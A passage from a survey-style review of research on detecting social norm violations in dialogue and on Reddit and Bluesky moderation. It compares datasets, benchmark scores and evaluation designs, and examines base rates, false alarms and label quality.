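3. The model describes the latest turn by the same four attributes. It also decides how many earlier turns it needs for this.
4. The system compares the turn with every chunk, one attribute at a time, and averages the four similarities. It keeps the best chunks whose averages are above the mean for all chunks.
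5. The model re-ranks these chunks and explains why the top one fits.
6. The model reads the recent dialogue, the attributes and the chunks. It returns the norm categories, a verdict on each and an explanation. It also writes a note about what the turn leads people to expect next, and this note becomes part of the prompt for the following turn.

To illustrate the retrieval step with an invented example, suppose a tenant tells a landlord, "You still haven't fixed the heating. Could you do it this week?" The norm document has only three chunks, and the similarities are these:

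| Attribute | Requests | Criticism | Greetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Relationship | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wording | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Conditions | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The mean of the three averages is (0.65 + 0.55 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.50. Norm-RAG keeps the chunks on requests and criticism, which score above the mean, and drops the one on greetings. The re-ranker might move criticism to the top, because most of the complaint is in the word "still". The final verdict could then be that the tenant's request and criticism were both acceptable.

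The cut-off is relative, so at least one chunk will exceed it unless all the averages are equal. The system will therefore retrieve a norm even when someone just mentions the time. The final prompt partly corrects for this by letting the model ignore irrelevant chunks.

Passing notes from turn to turn is sensible. After Priya's bad news, the note would presumably record that she could expect sympathy, so Tom's boast would look wrong even if the system had dropped her exact words from the recent dialogue. NormSage carries no such notes between its separate five-line chunks.

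Under the published prompt, the model must assign at least two categories to each turn, although most turns in the corpus have only one. It must also give any turn without a norm the category "No Norm" and the status "Violation". An assistant that relied on the status alone would flag every remark about the time as a violation. It would probably flag Tom's remark too, but only because that remark fits no category.

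### What the accuracy scores show

Sahu and colleagues compared Norm-RAG with models that saw only the latest turn and with models that saw the whole conversation. The table shows accuracy on the 835 turns.

| Model | Method | Norm category | Adherence or violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Latest turn | 64.6% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | Norm-RAG | 70.4% | 63.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Latest turn | 56.4% | 44.7% |
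| Llama 3.1 8B | Whole conversation | 57.4% | 45.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Norm-RAG | 64.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | Latest turn | 61.1% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | Whole conversation | 62.3% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | Norm-RAG | 67.9% | 60.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | Latest turn | 66.4% | 58.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | Whole conversation | 67.8% | 61.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | Norm-RAG | 69.1% | 60.2% |

Giving the models the whole conversation added only 0.7 to 3.0 percentage points. Norm-RAG then added 7.0 points on categories and 9.0 on verdicts for Llama, the weakest model, and 5.6 and 3.1 points for Qwen. Phi-4 gained 1.3 points on categories but lost 1.4 on verdicts. Sahu and colleagues suspect that the longer prompts disrupted Phi-4's reasoning.

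The gain for OpenAI's models is harder to interpret because, according to the table's labels, the plain model was GPT-4o-mini and the one inside Norm-RAG was GPT-4o, which is larger. If the labels are right, some of the improvement may come from the larger model. Much stronger models have also appeared since, so none of these scores reflect what models can do now.

The team also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. With GPT-4o, Norm-RAG's category accuracy was 66.1% when it split the norm document into chunks of fixed length. Accuracy rose to 67.4% with chunks based on sentence similarity, 69.2% with the four attributes, and 70.4% with the notes from earlier turns. Each gain is too small to be sure of with only 835 turns, though Qwen's scores rose in the same order. On SocialDial, a larger collection of Chinese dialogues, Norm-RAG improved category accuracy by 2.6 to 4.8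 points.

Sahu and colleagues did not publish separate results for Spanish and Mandarin. These would be useful because a detector that does well on the Spanish conversations may do badly on the Mandarin ones, where violations are much rarer.

A bigger problem is that about 88% of the labels are adherence. Given the categories, a program that always answered "adherence" would get about 88% of the verdicts right, while the best score in the table is 63.6%. Sahu and colleagues don't define a correct answer for turns with several labels, but they may have counted a verdict only when the category was also right. If so, GPT-4o gave the right verdict for about 90% of the categories it identified (63.6 / 70.4), hardly better than always answering "adherence". The published scores don't include precision or recall for violations, so they don't show whether Norm-RAG can detect violations.

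### Violations on demand

MINDS has only 216 violation labels, too few to train a detector. Wu and Goldwasser (2026) point out in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that conversations collected from YouTube and forums also rarely contain explicit violations. Many researchers have therefore paid people to write conversations that contain violations, or had a language model write them.

*NormDial* contains 4,231 generated dialogues with 29,550 turns, based on 133 Chinese and 134 American norms. For each norm, ChatGPT invented a setting, expanded it into a situation and wrote a dialogue. In a separate step, it summarised the norm as a short action, identified which characters should perform it, and labelled each turn as adherence, violation or irrelevant. Two annotators then corrected the labels for 200 dialogues in each language, 2,784 turns in all.

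| Label | Precision, Chinese | Recall, Chinese | Precision, English | Recall, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 78.4% | 84.3% | 77.0% | 89.7% |
| Irrelevant | 94.4% | 80.7% | 95.9% | 68.6% |
| Violation | 53.6% | 85.6% | 51.2% | 98.8% |

ChatGPT missed very few violations in the English dialogues, but nearly half of the turns it flagged were harmless. Many of these false alarms were turns that led up to the violation. In the lunch-table example, this would be like flagging Priya for mentioning her failed purchase. ChatGPT could evidently detect that a dialogue contained a violation but was poor at locating it.

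The model also had more help than a real assistant would have, because the prompt included the norm and a description of the situation. The annotators started from ChatGPT's labels, so they may have accepted some doubtful ones.

Varimalla and colleagues tested video models on about 1,000 pairs of video clips and norms and found that the models, like ChatGPT on text, did worse on violations than on adherence.

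### Mixing human and generated dialogue

For *RENOVI*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2024) had fifteen trained people who knew Chinese culture write 512 Chinese dialogues, and used ChatGPT to generate another 8,746. The human writers worked from set scenarios and had to include at least one turn that kept or broke a given norm, although the paper describes their dialogues as real data. Violations made up 14% of the turns in the human-written dialogues (1,076 of 7,830) and 28% in ChatGPT's.

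Unlike Sahu and colleagues, this team published its agreement figures. Two inspectors reviewed the labels of all the human-written dialogues and 500 of the generated ones. Agreement was highest on whether a turn broke a norm (kappa 0.68), lower on whether the violation was serious (0.59), and lowest on the norm category (0.55). Disagreements remained in 19% of the human-written dialogues and 37% of the generated ones, and the chief annotator settled them.

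Zhan and colleagues then trained small language models on human-written dialogues, generated dialogues or both, and tested them on human-written dialogues that they had set aside. These are the F1 scores for a Chinese version of BERT:

| Training data | Norm category | Adherence or violation |
|---|---|---|
| About 300 human-written dialogues | 51.4% | 59.3% |
| 8,746 generated dialogues | 27.9% | 58.8% |
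| Both | 59.7% | 69.7% |

Three hundred dialogues written by people were far more useful for labelling norm categories than almost thirty times as many written by ChatGPT. One likely reason is that ChatGPT covered the categories in different proportions. For example, criticism made up 24% of its labelled norms, more than twice the share in the human-written set. The two sources were about equally useful for labelling violations, and using both scored roughly ten points higher than using either alone.

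The generated dialogues therefore helped only when combined with human-written ones, and not on every task. When BERT predicted how serious a violation was, its F1 fell slightly with the mixed data, from 71.8% to 70.9%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version of ChatGPT that the team tested without additional training, scored 45.9% on norm categories, below BERT trained on the human-written dialogues alone.

The same pool of writers produced the test dialogues and the human-written training dialogues, so the ten-point gain may not carry over to spontaneous speech. Wu and Goldwasser came a little closer to testing this with the sitcom *Friends*. They took 1,096 cases in which one character's remark turned another's mood from positive to negative and treated them as likely violations. Llama 3.1 8B detected 16.3% of them without extra training and 15.1% after training on *NormDial*.

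Wu and Goldwasser suspected that stories written to break a given norm are too contrived. For their own collection, they had ChatGPT invent two characters and a plausible conflict, write the conversation, and only then look for violations. ChatGPT found 5,709 violations in 23,423 turns, and people judged 82% of a sample to be valid. But training Llama on this collection raised its score on *Friends* only to 17.5%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. The test itself partly explains the low scores, since a remark can spoil someone's mood without breaking a norm, as Priya's news presumably did.

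### Dialogues in which people make amends

Most generated dialogues that contain a violation also stop before anyone reacts properly. *NormGenesis* (Hong, Choi and Kim, 2025) added a third type of dialogue, in which someone breaks a norm and then repairs the damage. Its 10,800 dialogues, generated with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in English, Chinese and Korean, are split equally between adherence, violation, and violation followed by repair. Every turn is labelled for adherence and for the speaker's intent and emotion, with a reason for the label.

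The English repairs most often began with an explanation, the Chinese ones with an apology and the Korean ones with empathy. Hong and colleagues treat this as cultural variation, but GPT-4.1 wrote the dialogues, so the pattern may only reflect how the model portrays the three cultures. It included an apology in more than 92% of the repairs in all three languages, whereas people who break norms in real life often say nothing or never learn that they broke one.

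Native speakers also rated the Chinese adherence dialogues as more natural than the violation dialogues, with scores of 4.6 and 3.1 out of 5. A detector trained on such data might learn to recognise stilted dialogue instead of rudeness.

Hong and colleagues trained models to continue conversations and asked people which continuation was better. In 100 conversations that contained a violation, people preferred the model trained on the new dialogues to one trained on *NormDial* 82% of the time. This is good evidence that examples of repair help a model respond to a violation, but the study did not test detection, because the model did not have to find the violation first.

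### The NIST evaluations

NIST ran the most ambitious tests of turn-level detection, using recordings and messages from the internet. The tests were part of the DARPA programme that also funded NormSage, *NormDial*, MINDS and the work of Zhan and colleagues. The test plans treat finding a known norm and discovering a new one as separate problems.

*Phase 1 Evaluation Plan for Computational Cultural Understanding Program* (Fiscus, Tong and colleagues, 2023) divided norms into known and hidden ones. Research teams received definitions and labelled examples of the known norms in advance. The hidden norms also occurred in the teams' development data, but NIST kept their names and labels secret until the test was over. A system had to discover the hidden norms itself and mark where they occurred in new material.

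NIST then revealed the hidden norms, and each team stated which of its discoveries matched which hidden norm. Several discoveries could match one hidden norm, because a system might divide up behaviour more finely than the annotators did, and one discovery could match several hidden norms. NIST did not score discoveries without a match. This was fair to teams that found real norms the annotators had missed, but it also let a system invent any number of false norms without losing points.

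A detection counted if the length of its overlap with the annotators' passage, divided by the total length the two passages cover, was above 0.2. For example, if the annotators marked seconds 10 to 20 of a video and the system marked seconds 15 to 25, the overlap is 5 seconds out of 15, or 0.33, so the detection counts.

Systems also had to label whether people kept or broke each norm, but NIST did not evaluate those labels at this stage. A system could get a perfect score by detecting that someone had made a request, even if it could not tell whether the request was rude.

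NIST opened a smaller test to outside researchers in 2024, with ten known norm categories and about 4,800 videos in Mandarin. In *Evaluation Plan for Computational Cultural Understanding Program Open Evaluation*, Tong, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) asked systems to mark norm adherence or violation in each segment, and planned to report precision and recall for each norm. Their worked example is inconsistent about false alarms in segments without any norm. They first count one against the system, which halves its precision on requests, but then say that scoring ignores such segments. If the scoring software followed the second rule, a system could have raised false alarms throughout ordinary small talk without lowering its score.

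A later round covered Mandarin, Spanish, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Turkish. *Computational Cultural Understanding Program Evaluation Plan for Eval3* (Tong, Fiscus and colleagues, 2025) let teams propose up to five additional norms. People would check a sample of each system's detections, and this time NIST would also evaluate the systems' verdicts on whether a norm was adhered to or violated. Checking detections gives a good estimate of precision but can't show what a system missed, so the plan relied on a very small set of independently labelled recordings to measure that.

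No scores from these tests appear to be public. NIST's *DARPA Computational Cultural Understanding (CCU) Program* (2026) refers to six rounds of evaluation and their plans but gives no results, and neither does NIST's page on the open test. This is a pity, because comparing scores for known and hidden norms would show how much harder discovery is than detection.

Most of the research also draws on one list of categories that the Linguistic Data Consortium drew up while annotating data for the programme. *NormDial* uses the list, Hong et al. and Varimalla et al. adapted it, and the categories in MINDS are nearly the same. Good results on all these collections would therefore not show that a model can handle norms outside the list, such as those about who takes the last biscuit.

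### False alarms when violations are rare

Precision falls as violations become rarer, so even a detector that seems excellent can be wrong about most of the turns it flags. Suppose one catches 90% of the 50 violations in 1,000 turns and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950. It flags 45 turns correctly and 95 wrongly, so its precision is only 32%.

In general, if r is the detector's recall, f the share of harmless turns that it flags and b the base rate, then

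precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The table applies the same hypothetical detector, with r = 0.9 and f = 0.1, to five base rates from the collections described above. The figures for Sahu and colleagues are shares of labels, and the others are shares of turns.

| Collection | Base rate | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Sahu and colleagues, Mandarin | 5.4% | 34% |
| Zhan and colleagues, human-written | 13.7% | 59% |
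| Sahu and colleagues, Spanish | 23.8% | 74% |
| Wu and Goldwasser, generated | 24.4% | 74% |
| Zhan and colleagues, generated | 28.4% | 78% |

A developer who tested this detector on ChatGPT's dialogues would find that nearly four in five of its flags were correct. In the Mandarin conversations, only one in three flags from the same detector would be correct. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that violations in real speech are as easy to spot as those ChatGPT wrote.

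The rarity of violations also makes human labels less reliable. If annotators mistook 2% of the Mandarin adherence cases for violations, more than 20 of the 63 violation labels would be wrong. This is another reason to want agreement figures for MINDS, preferably for violations alone, because high overall agreement could come almost entirely from turns that everybody finds harmless.

How much false alarms matter depends on how the flags are used. A researcher looking for interesting passages in 1,000 turns may be happy to read the 140 that the detector flags. But in a conversation of 27 turns, an assistant with the same detector would interrupt about four times and be right about once. For nine in ten interruptions to be correct without missing more violations, the detector could wrongly flag only about 5 of the 950 harmless turns in the 1,000, instead of 95.

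## Identifying which community rule a Reddit comment breaks

Reddit supplies violations that people objected to at the time, whereas in staged and generated conversations annotators decide afterwards what counts as a violation. The site hosts hundreds of thousands of communities, called subreddits, whose volunteer moderators post their own rules and remove comments that break them. Moderators often reply to the offender and name the rule. Researchers can therefore test whether a model picks the same rule as the moderator, which is harder than noticing that a comment breaks some rule.

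### Norms at three levels

Chandrasekharan, Samory, Jhaver and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, analysed 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 top subreddits removed over ten months. They found macro norms, which hold across most of Reddit; meso norms, which certain groups of subreddits share; and micro norms, which are specific to individual, fairly unusual subreddits.

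Removed comments aren't labelled with the norm they broke, so the researchers had to infer the norms. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) describes how they selected comments that counted as violations in at least 85 of the 100 subreddits, grouped them by topic with software, and read them to work out what each group had in common. They found eight macro norms, which Park, Seering and Bernstein list with slightly wider definitions in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022). The norms prohibit personal attacks, misogynistic or vulgar slurs, bigotry, inflammatory political claims, links to pornography, abuse of moderators, attacks on Reddit or its communities, and telling people that they are too sensitive.

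Most of these would be bad manners elsewhere too, and the internet text a model is trained on presumably includes many people objecting to them. Micro norms are harder because a model can learn them only from the community itself, from its posted rules or from what its moderators do.

### NormVio and the moderators' replies

Because the reasons for removals were missing, Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, started from moderators' replies. They took the latest 500 comments by each moderator of the 100,000 most popular subreddits and kept those that replied to a removed comment and either gave a rule number or quoted a rule word for word. They then recovered the removed comments from a public archive.

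The resulting dataset, NormVio, contains about 52,000 conversations from 3,200 communities. About 20,000 of them end in a comment that a moderator removed. The other 32,000 come from the same posts, but moderators did not intervene in them.

The communities had 7.7 rules each on average, and worded them differently. To compare them, Park and colleagues trained classifiers on 3,789 rules that other researchers had sorted by hand. They used the classifiers to assign every rule to one or more of 21 types, which they merged into nine, such as incivility, spam and off-topic comments. A removed comment's label is the type of rule the moderator cited. Classifying the rules automatically added some errors to these labels, since the classifiers had an average F1 of 75%, and only 46% for rules against low-quality content.

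Most earlier research on automated moderation focused on hate speech, which made up a small minority of the violations in NormVio. Incivility and hate speech together accounted for only 55% of the removed comments. Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, missed 42% of all violations.

The team then trained BERT-based detectors for each of the nine types and varied the context they received. The best version had an average F1 of 79%, about 1.5 times that of detectors without context. Adding the subreddit's name helped with every type of violation. Adding the earlier conversation helped with violations of format and content rules but made little difference for incivility and harassment.

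In one case where the conversation helps, a user posts a link with the words "I found it". Without the earlier conversation, the link could be a formatting violation. But the same user's previous message asks where to buy the product, so the user was probably advertising it.

The reason the community's name alone helps so much is less obvious. In a community for the game World of Warcraft, one user called another a stupid idiot, and a moderator cited the rule on civility. The detector given only the comment labelled it harassment, which counted as an error because this community has no separate rule on harassment. The detector also given the name labelled it incivility. Adding the name corrected 154 false alarms for harassment, 106 of which were cases of incivility.

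Much of the benefit for harassment therefore came from learning which rule each community applies to insults. This helps moderators, but it is weak evidence that the detector learned what each community finds offensive. Park and colleagues also randomly split the removed comments into training and test sets, so many communities probably appeared in both.

To name the exact rule, the team trained a second kind of model, which read a comment with the text of one rule and decided whether the comment broke it. The training data included removed comments paired with the wrong rule from the same subreddit, so the model could not just flag everything that sounded rude. In the test, the model checked each comment against all of the community's rules. The conversation and the community's name helped much less once the model could read the rules.

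A model that takes the rules as input can also be used in communities that were not in its training data. *Asking For It* (2025) trained small models on data from Reddit and Lemmy, a similar network, to choose the best-fitting rule from a community's full list. It reports good results on new communities and new rules.

### PluRule and current models

*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test for general-purpose models, with 13,371 pairs of comments from 1,989 communities in nine languages. In each pair, one comment drew a moderator's reply about a particular rule. The other comes from the same discussion, often the same branch, and drew no such reply. When several comments could be the second in a pair, the researchers favoured unpopular ones, which makes the test harder.

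The model classifies each comment separately. Given the community's description, all its rules and the surrounding discussion, the model outputs either one of the rules or "No rules broken". Half of the comments break a rule, so always answering "No rules broken" would be right 50% of the time.

In a discussion of a hotel development in r/santamonica, one user told another, "You must work for Dell," then called the developer a "right wing a-hole". The moderator cited a rule against accusing people of being paid shills. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 received no credit because it chose the rule about respecting other users.

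The table shows results on the 2,834 test pairs when the models had the full context, including images. The Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model | Accuracy | Violations matched to the right rule | Harmless comments passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "No rules broken" | 50.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 48.4% | 32.6% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 49.8% | 29.9% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 52.3% | 31.6% | 72.9% |
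| Qwen3-VL 30B, thinking version | 49.5% | 40.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 57.4% | 41.7% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 57.6% | 42.6% | 72.7% |

GPT-5.2 is barely more accurate than the trivial program, as Kachwala and colleagues stress, but it found the exact rule for 43% of violations, while the trivial program catches none. The communities in the test had 7.5 rules on average, so random guessing would find the right rule far less often. The more serious problem is that GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless comments. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may well score higher.

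Context again made little difference. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning scored 55.0% when given only the comment and the rules, and at best 57.7% with more context. Including images did not improve the score.

GPT-5.2's scores also varied by type of rule, from 69% on civility and 63% on self-promotion to 44% on relevance, 43% on low-effort comments and 30% on rules about location. Kachwala and colleagues conclude that models can enforce universal norms but not local ones. This fits the three levels of norms, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. The low-effort category has only 21 test pairs, so its score has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Across all categories, the link between how widespread a type of rule is and how well models enforce it was weak, and statistically significant for only one of the models. The conclusion rests mainly on civility and self-promotion, which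 are both very common and comparatively easy.

### Several violations at once, and rules that change

The Santa Monica comment arguably broke both rules, but PluRule accepts only one answer. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) tested models on texts that break several rules. They took offensive texts from public datasets and had a language model merge some of them, so that one text might contain racism, sexism and an insult. Models had to find every violation in 1,400 texts, using twelve labels. Of the 980 texts with a violation, 81% had at least two.

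Models found common violations but often missed rare ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.79 across all labels pooled together, a measure that gives frequent labels such as "insult" the most weight. Its macro-F1, which weights every label equally, was 0.54. Most models labeled more than 93% of the harmless texts as harmless.

In a second test, models judged 2,000 texts under four sets of rules, one each for live news comments, video-game tournament chat, shopping reviews and a programming forum. Anything the rules did not forbid was allowed. Ordinary insults broke the rules for shopping reviews but not those for game chat. Moderating Reddit poses a similar difficulty because rules differ between communities. For example, r/RoastMe exists so that people can insult one another's looks.

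GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, had a precision of 72% under the shopping rules and 51% under the game-chat rules. Dong and colleagues suspect that models react to offensive words even when the rules permit them. That is plausible, but a difference in base rates may also contribute. General insults are the most common violation in the data, so a rule set that allows them leaves fewer comments in violation, and precision would fall even if the model followed both sets of rules equally well.

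The labels are also questionable. Three models (DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o) voted on each text, and people decided only when all three disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4 was one of the best models on the first test, as expected, since it had helped choose the labels.

Longer reasoning gave mixed results in both studies. With longer reasoning, DeepSeek V3.1's macro-F1 on the first GMP test fell from 0.57 to 0.47, but its average F1 on the changing rules rose from 0.60 to 0.65. In PluRule, the thinking version of the largest Qwen model matched more violations to the right rule than the ordinary version but also wrongly flagged many more harmless comments.

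### Past decisions as guidance

Posted rules leave a lot open. A newcomer can't tell from "No low-effort posts" how much effort is enough, but might be able to tell from a few earlier removals. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (October 2026) used PluRule to test whether past decisions help a model apply the rules.

The experiment tested two systems, Jev and Laya, that read text as a language model does but return a choice and a probability instead of a written answer. For each comment, software found the five most similar comments from the same subreddit and showed the system how moderators had dealt with them, along with the full list of rules. For comparison, the same system was also given the full list of rules without the past decisions.

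| System and test | | Accuracy | Violations matched to the right rule | Harmless comments passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, six large communities | Rules only | 52.7% | 37.1% | 68.3% |
| | With past decisions | 65.1% | 62.3% | 67.8% |
| Jev, test set | Rules only | 48.4% | 35.3% | 61.4% |
| | With past decisions | 53.6% | 43.9% | 63.2% |
| Laya, six large communities | Rules only | 38.1% | 1.6% | 74.5% |
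| | With past decisions | 36.7% | 5.4% | 67.9% |
| Laya, test set | Rules only | 35.8% | 3.9% | 67.7% |
| | With past decisions | 37.1% | 6.3% | 67.9% |

In the six communities with the most data, among them r/changemyview, r/excel and r/pokemontrades, past decisions raised Jev's accuracy by 12.35 points. All of the gain came on comments that broke a rule. Jev flagged harmless comments about as often as it did without past decisions.

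Past decisions helped Jev notice violations, and helped even more with naming the rule. With the rules alone, it flagged 60% of the violations and named the right rule for about three in five of those. Adding past decisions raised these figures to 74% and more than four in five. As with the community names in NormVio, part of what Jev learned was which rule a subreddit's moderators tend to cite.

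The moderator decisions used in this experiment could include some made after the comment in question. Mazzoni and Failla therefore repeated the experiment on two sets of held-out comments, using only decisions from PluRule's training data. Accuracy still rose, by 11.4 points on one set and 12.9 on the other, so the gain does not depend on later decisions.

The gain on PluRule's almost complete test set was only 5.20 points. One reason is that 1,128 of the 1,989 communities have no decisions in the training data, so the software had nothing to retrieve for their test pairs, which make up about 40% of the total. If all of the improvement came from the other 60%, the average gain there was nearly 9 points.

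When Jev saw only the past decisions and could choose only among the rules cited in them, it reached 58.3% accuracy on the test set, slightly above GPT-5.2's best score. But this version named the right rule for only 27% of violations, far fewer than GPT-5.2 did. It scored well because it let through 90% of the harmless comments, so comparing accuracy alone would favor the worse detector.

### Written policy or worked examples

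A platform could also give a model examples instead of a long policy. In September 2026, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, using posts from Bluesky, a social network with one set of rules for everybody. In one test, the models received the platform's policy, which was about 3,000 words long and included definitions, reasons and detailed instructions. In another, the same models received ten examples of each kind of violation and ten safe posts.

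On a random sample of 1,000 posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the examples. Only about 27 of the posts were unsafe, too few for the difference to be meaningful. The examples were much less practical because they made an open model more than six times slower and roughly tripled the cost of the commercial ones. The policy's detailed instructions were especially useful because they stopped models from flagging too many posts.

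The three studies that tested examples got different results:

| Study | Examples | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazzoni and Failla, six communities | Five similar past decisions | Rules alone | Accuracy +12.4 points for Jev, −1.4 for Laya |
| Mazzoni and Failla, test set | Five similar past decisions | Rules alone | Accuracy +5.2 points for Jev, +1.4 for Laya |
| Dong and colleagues, several violations | Two demonstrations | No examples | F1 unchanged |
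| Dong and colleagues, changing rules | Two demonstrations | No examples | F1 +0.03 |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Ten typical posts per violation, ten safe posts | Full written policy | F1 0.59 against 0.60 |

Some of these findings only seem to conflict, because the studies tested different things. Mazzoni and Failla added examples to the rules, while Majumdar and colleagues replaced the policy with examples. GMP used the same two demonstrations for every text, which can show a model what the task is but not how a particular community applies its rules.

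The findings do conflict on whether similar examples help. Jev improved when it was given the most similar past cases, but models in the Bluesky experiment did better with typical posts than with the most similar ones. The Bluesky team drew its similar posts only from moderated posts, so violations far outnumbered safe posts in the prompt and the models flagged too much. Jev's past cases also included harmless comments. When Mazzoni and Failla ran Jev on text versions of the same Bluesky posts, with both violating and safe posts as similar examples, its accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.7%. Similar cases therefore seem to help when they show what moderators allow as well as what they remove, although Laya's results suggest that some systems cannot use them.

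A system based on past moderation decisions also inherits any bias or inconsistency in them, as Mazzoni and Failla point out. If a community's moderators were lenient with regulars and strict with strangers, the system would be too. Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, instead extract moderators' hidden criteria from removals, so people can at least read them.

### Moderators' decisions as the answer key

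All the Reddit scores are based on the assumption that moderators were right. Kachwala and colleagues checked their automatic labels by having three team members read 100 moderator comments and decide which rule each one was about. The labels matched their answers 96% of the time. This shows that the labels record what the moderators wrote, but it does not test whether the moderators chose the best rule or whether the supposedly harmless comments were harmless.

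Many violations go unnoticed. Park, Seering and Bernstein trained a classifier for each of 97 popular subreddits to predict what its moderators would remove. They then had crowd workers check a sample of the comments flagged by at least 80 classifiers against the eight macro norms. They estimated that about 6% of the comments still online from 2016–17, and about 4% of those from December 2020, broke at least one of the norms. Moderators had removed only about one violation in twenty in the first period and one in ten in the second. Some of the remaining violations were left up deliberately, since a few communities allow vulgar or sexual comments. The estimates exclude violations of purely local rules.

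Violations that moderators miss matter little for overall accuracy on PluRule. If 5% of the comments it labels harmless were really violations, a perfect model would appear to flag that 5% wrongly and would score 97.5%. Missed violations matter far more when researchers label every comment in a community by whether moderators removed it. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 comments break a rule and moderators remove 50 of them. A perfect detector would flag all 500, but the test would count 450 of those as false alarms and measure the detector's precision as 10%. A detector that flagged only the 50 removed comments would get 100%.

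NormVio and PluRule are also unrepresentative because they include only violations for which a moderator publicly gave a reason. Kachwala and colleagues note that moderators often remove the worst comments without explanation, so PluRule probably leans towards milder violations. These may be harder to detect than the average violation, so the scores could understate how well models detect violations in general.

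Subreddits also change their rules. PluRule's comments date from before March 2023, but its rules are those of November 2025, so a model may have to choose from rules that did not exist when the moderator acted. PluRule's matching method can handle rules that moderators have reworded or renumbered, but not rules they have added or dropped. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) traced the rules of subreddits up to July 2023 and sorted them into seven broad regimes, such as basic civility. Most kinds of subreddit changed regime about once, and the most changeable kinds about twice.

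Finally, moderators disagree with one another. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) used moderation logs to study cases in which moderators of the same subreddit took different actions. In these cases, language models agreed with moderators' removals more consistently than with their approvals. A test that records only one moderator's action can mark a model wrong when its answer matches another moderator's.

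Independent labels do not remove the problem. Majumdar and colleagues labelled their Bluesky posts themselves and agreed well overall (kappa 0.81). They judged 16% of the posts that Bluesky had moderated to be safe, and 35% of similar but unmoderated posts to be unsafe. But when two models gave different labels, two of the researchers often disagreed about which model had decided better (kappa 0.27). On cases like these, a model's error rate depends largely on who labelled the posts.

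Some of a model's measured errors on Reddit are real mistakes, such as accusing someone who did nothing wrong. Others arise because the moderators missed a violation, the comment broke two rules, the rules used were from the wrong year, or the case was a judgement call. The published scores do not separate the two kinds. People from each community could separate them by reviewing a sample of the supposed errors without knowing what the moderator had decided. As another check, Park and colleagues suggest testing models on the decisions of moderators who are absent from the training data.

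Even with better labels, a test in which half the comments are violations would not represent a live feed, where few are. If 5% of comments broke a rule, a model with GPT-5.2's PluRule scores would correctly identify both a violation and the rule it broke in fewer than one in twelve of its flags. The true figure may be higher, because PluRule's harmless comments come from discussions where somebody broke a rule and are probably harder to judge than most harmless comments.

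The Bluesky study measured the effect directly. Among posts the platform had already moderated, 88% of Gemini 3.5's flags and 87% of those from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were correct. In the random sample, where 2.7% of the posts were unsafe, 55% and 31% of their flags were correct. Bluesky's own system flagged no safe posts in that sample, but it caught only 12% of the unsafe ones.

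## Explaining why something was judged a violation

When violations are rare, many of a detector's flags are false alarms, and someone has to sort them from the real violations. This is easier if each flag comes with a reason. In rule-naming tests such as NormVio's, a model only has to name the broken rule, but a user who learns that a comment broke the civility rule may still not know which words broke it, or how.

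### What a useful explanation contains

A useful explanation has five parts: the norm and the group that holds it, the words at issue and who wrote them, the reasoning that connects the words to the norm, any exception or competing norm, and the model's confidence.

Zhang and colleagues used a template to write training data for their norm generator. When someone in a scene departs from a norm, the writer has to explain what the practice is in that setting, which part of the conduct departs from it, and the reason for the practice if the source gives one. The writer has to keep any exceptions and may not call a practice "common" or "expected" unless the source does. The writer also may not use verdict words such as "rude" or "offensive" in the sentence about the departure. Leaving out verdict words makes the explanation easier to check, because people can usually settle whether a remark departs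 from a practice more easily than whether it was rude.

The explanation should name the speaker, because one person can break a norm that another follows. Fung and colleagues named a speaker in their prompts for the same reason.

When people explain a violation, they most often leave out the step that connects the words to the norm they broke. *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2025) shows one way to set out this step. Its method for checking compliance with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, breaks a claim of compliance into smaller claims, arguments and evidence. A language model then tests the links between them. If a link fails, the reader can see which part of the case is not supported. Few social norms are as precise as the GDPR, but two or three links are often enough to connect words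 to a norm.

Many actions follow one norm and break another. For example, a person who reports a crime shows courage but gives up some safety. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Explainable Ethical Assessment on Human Behaviors by Generating Conflicting Social Norms* and argue that a system should present the norms for and against an action.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) suggests that explanations should state how uncertain a model is, so that readers can judge how far to rely on it. *MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) does this by showing moderators when the classifiers behind a verdict disagree.

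### A full explanation and a vague one

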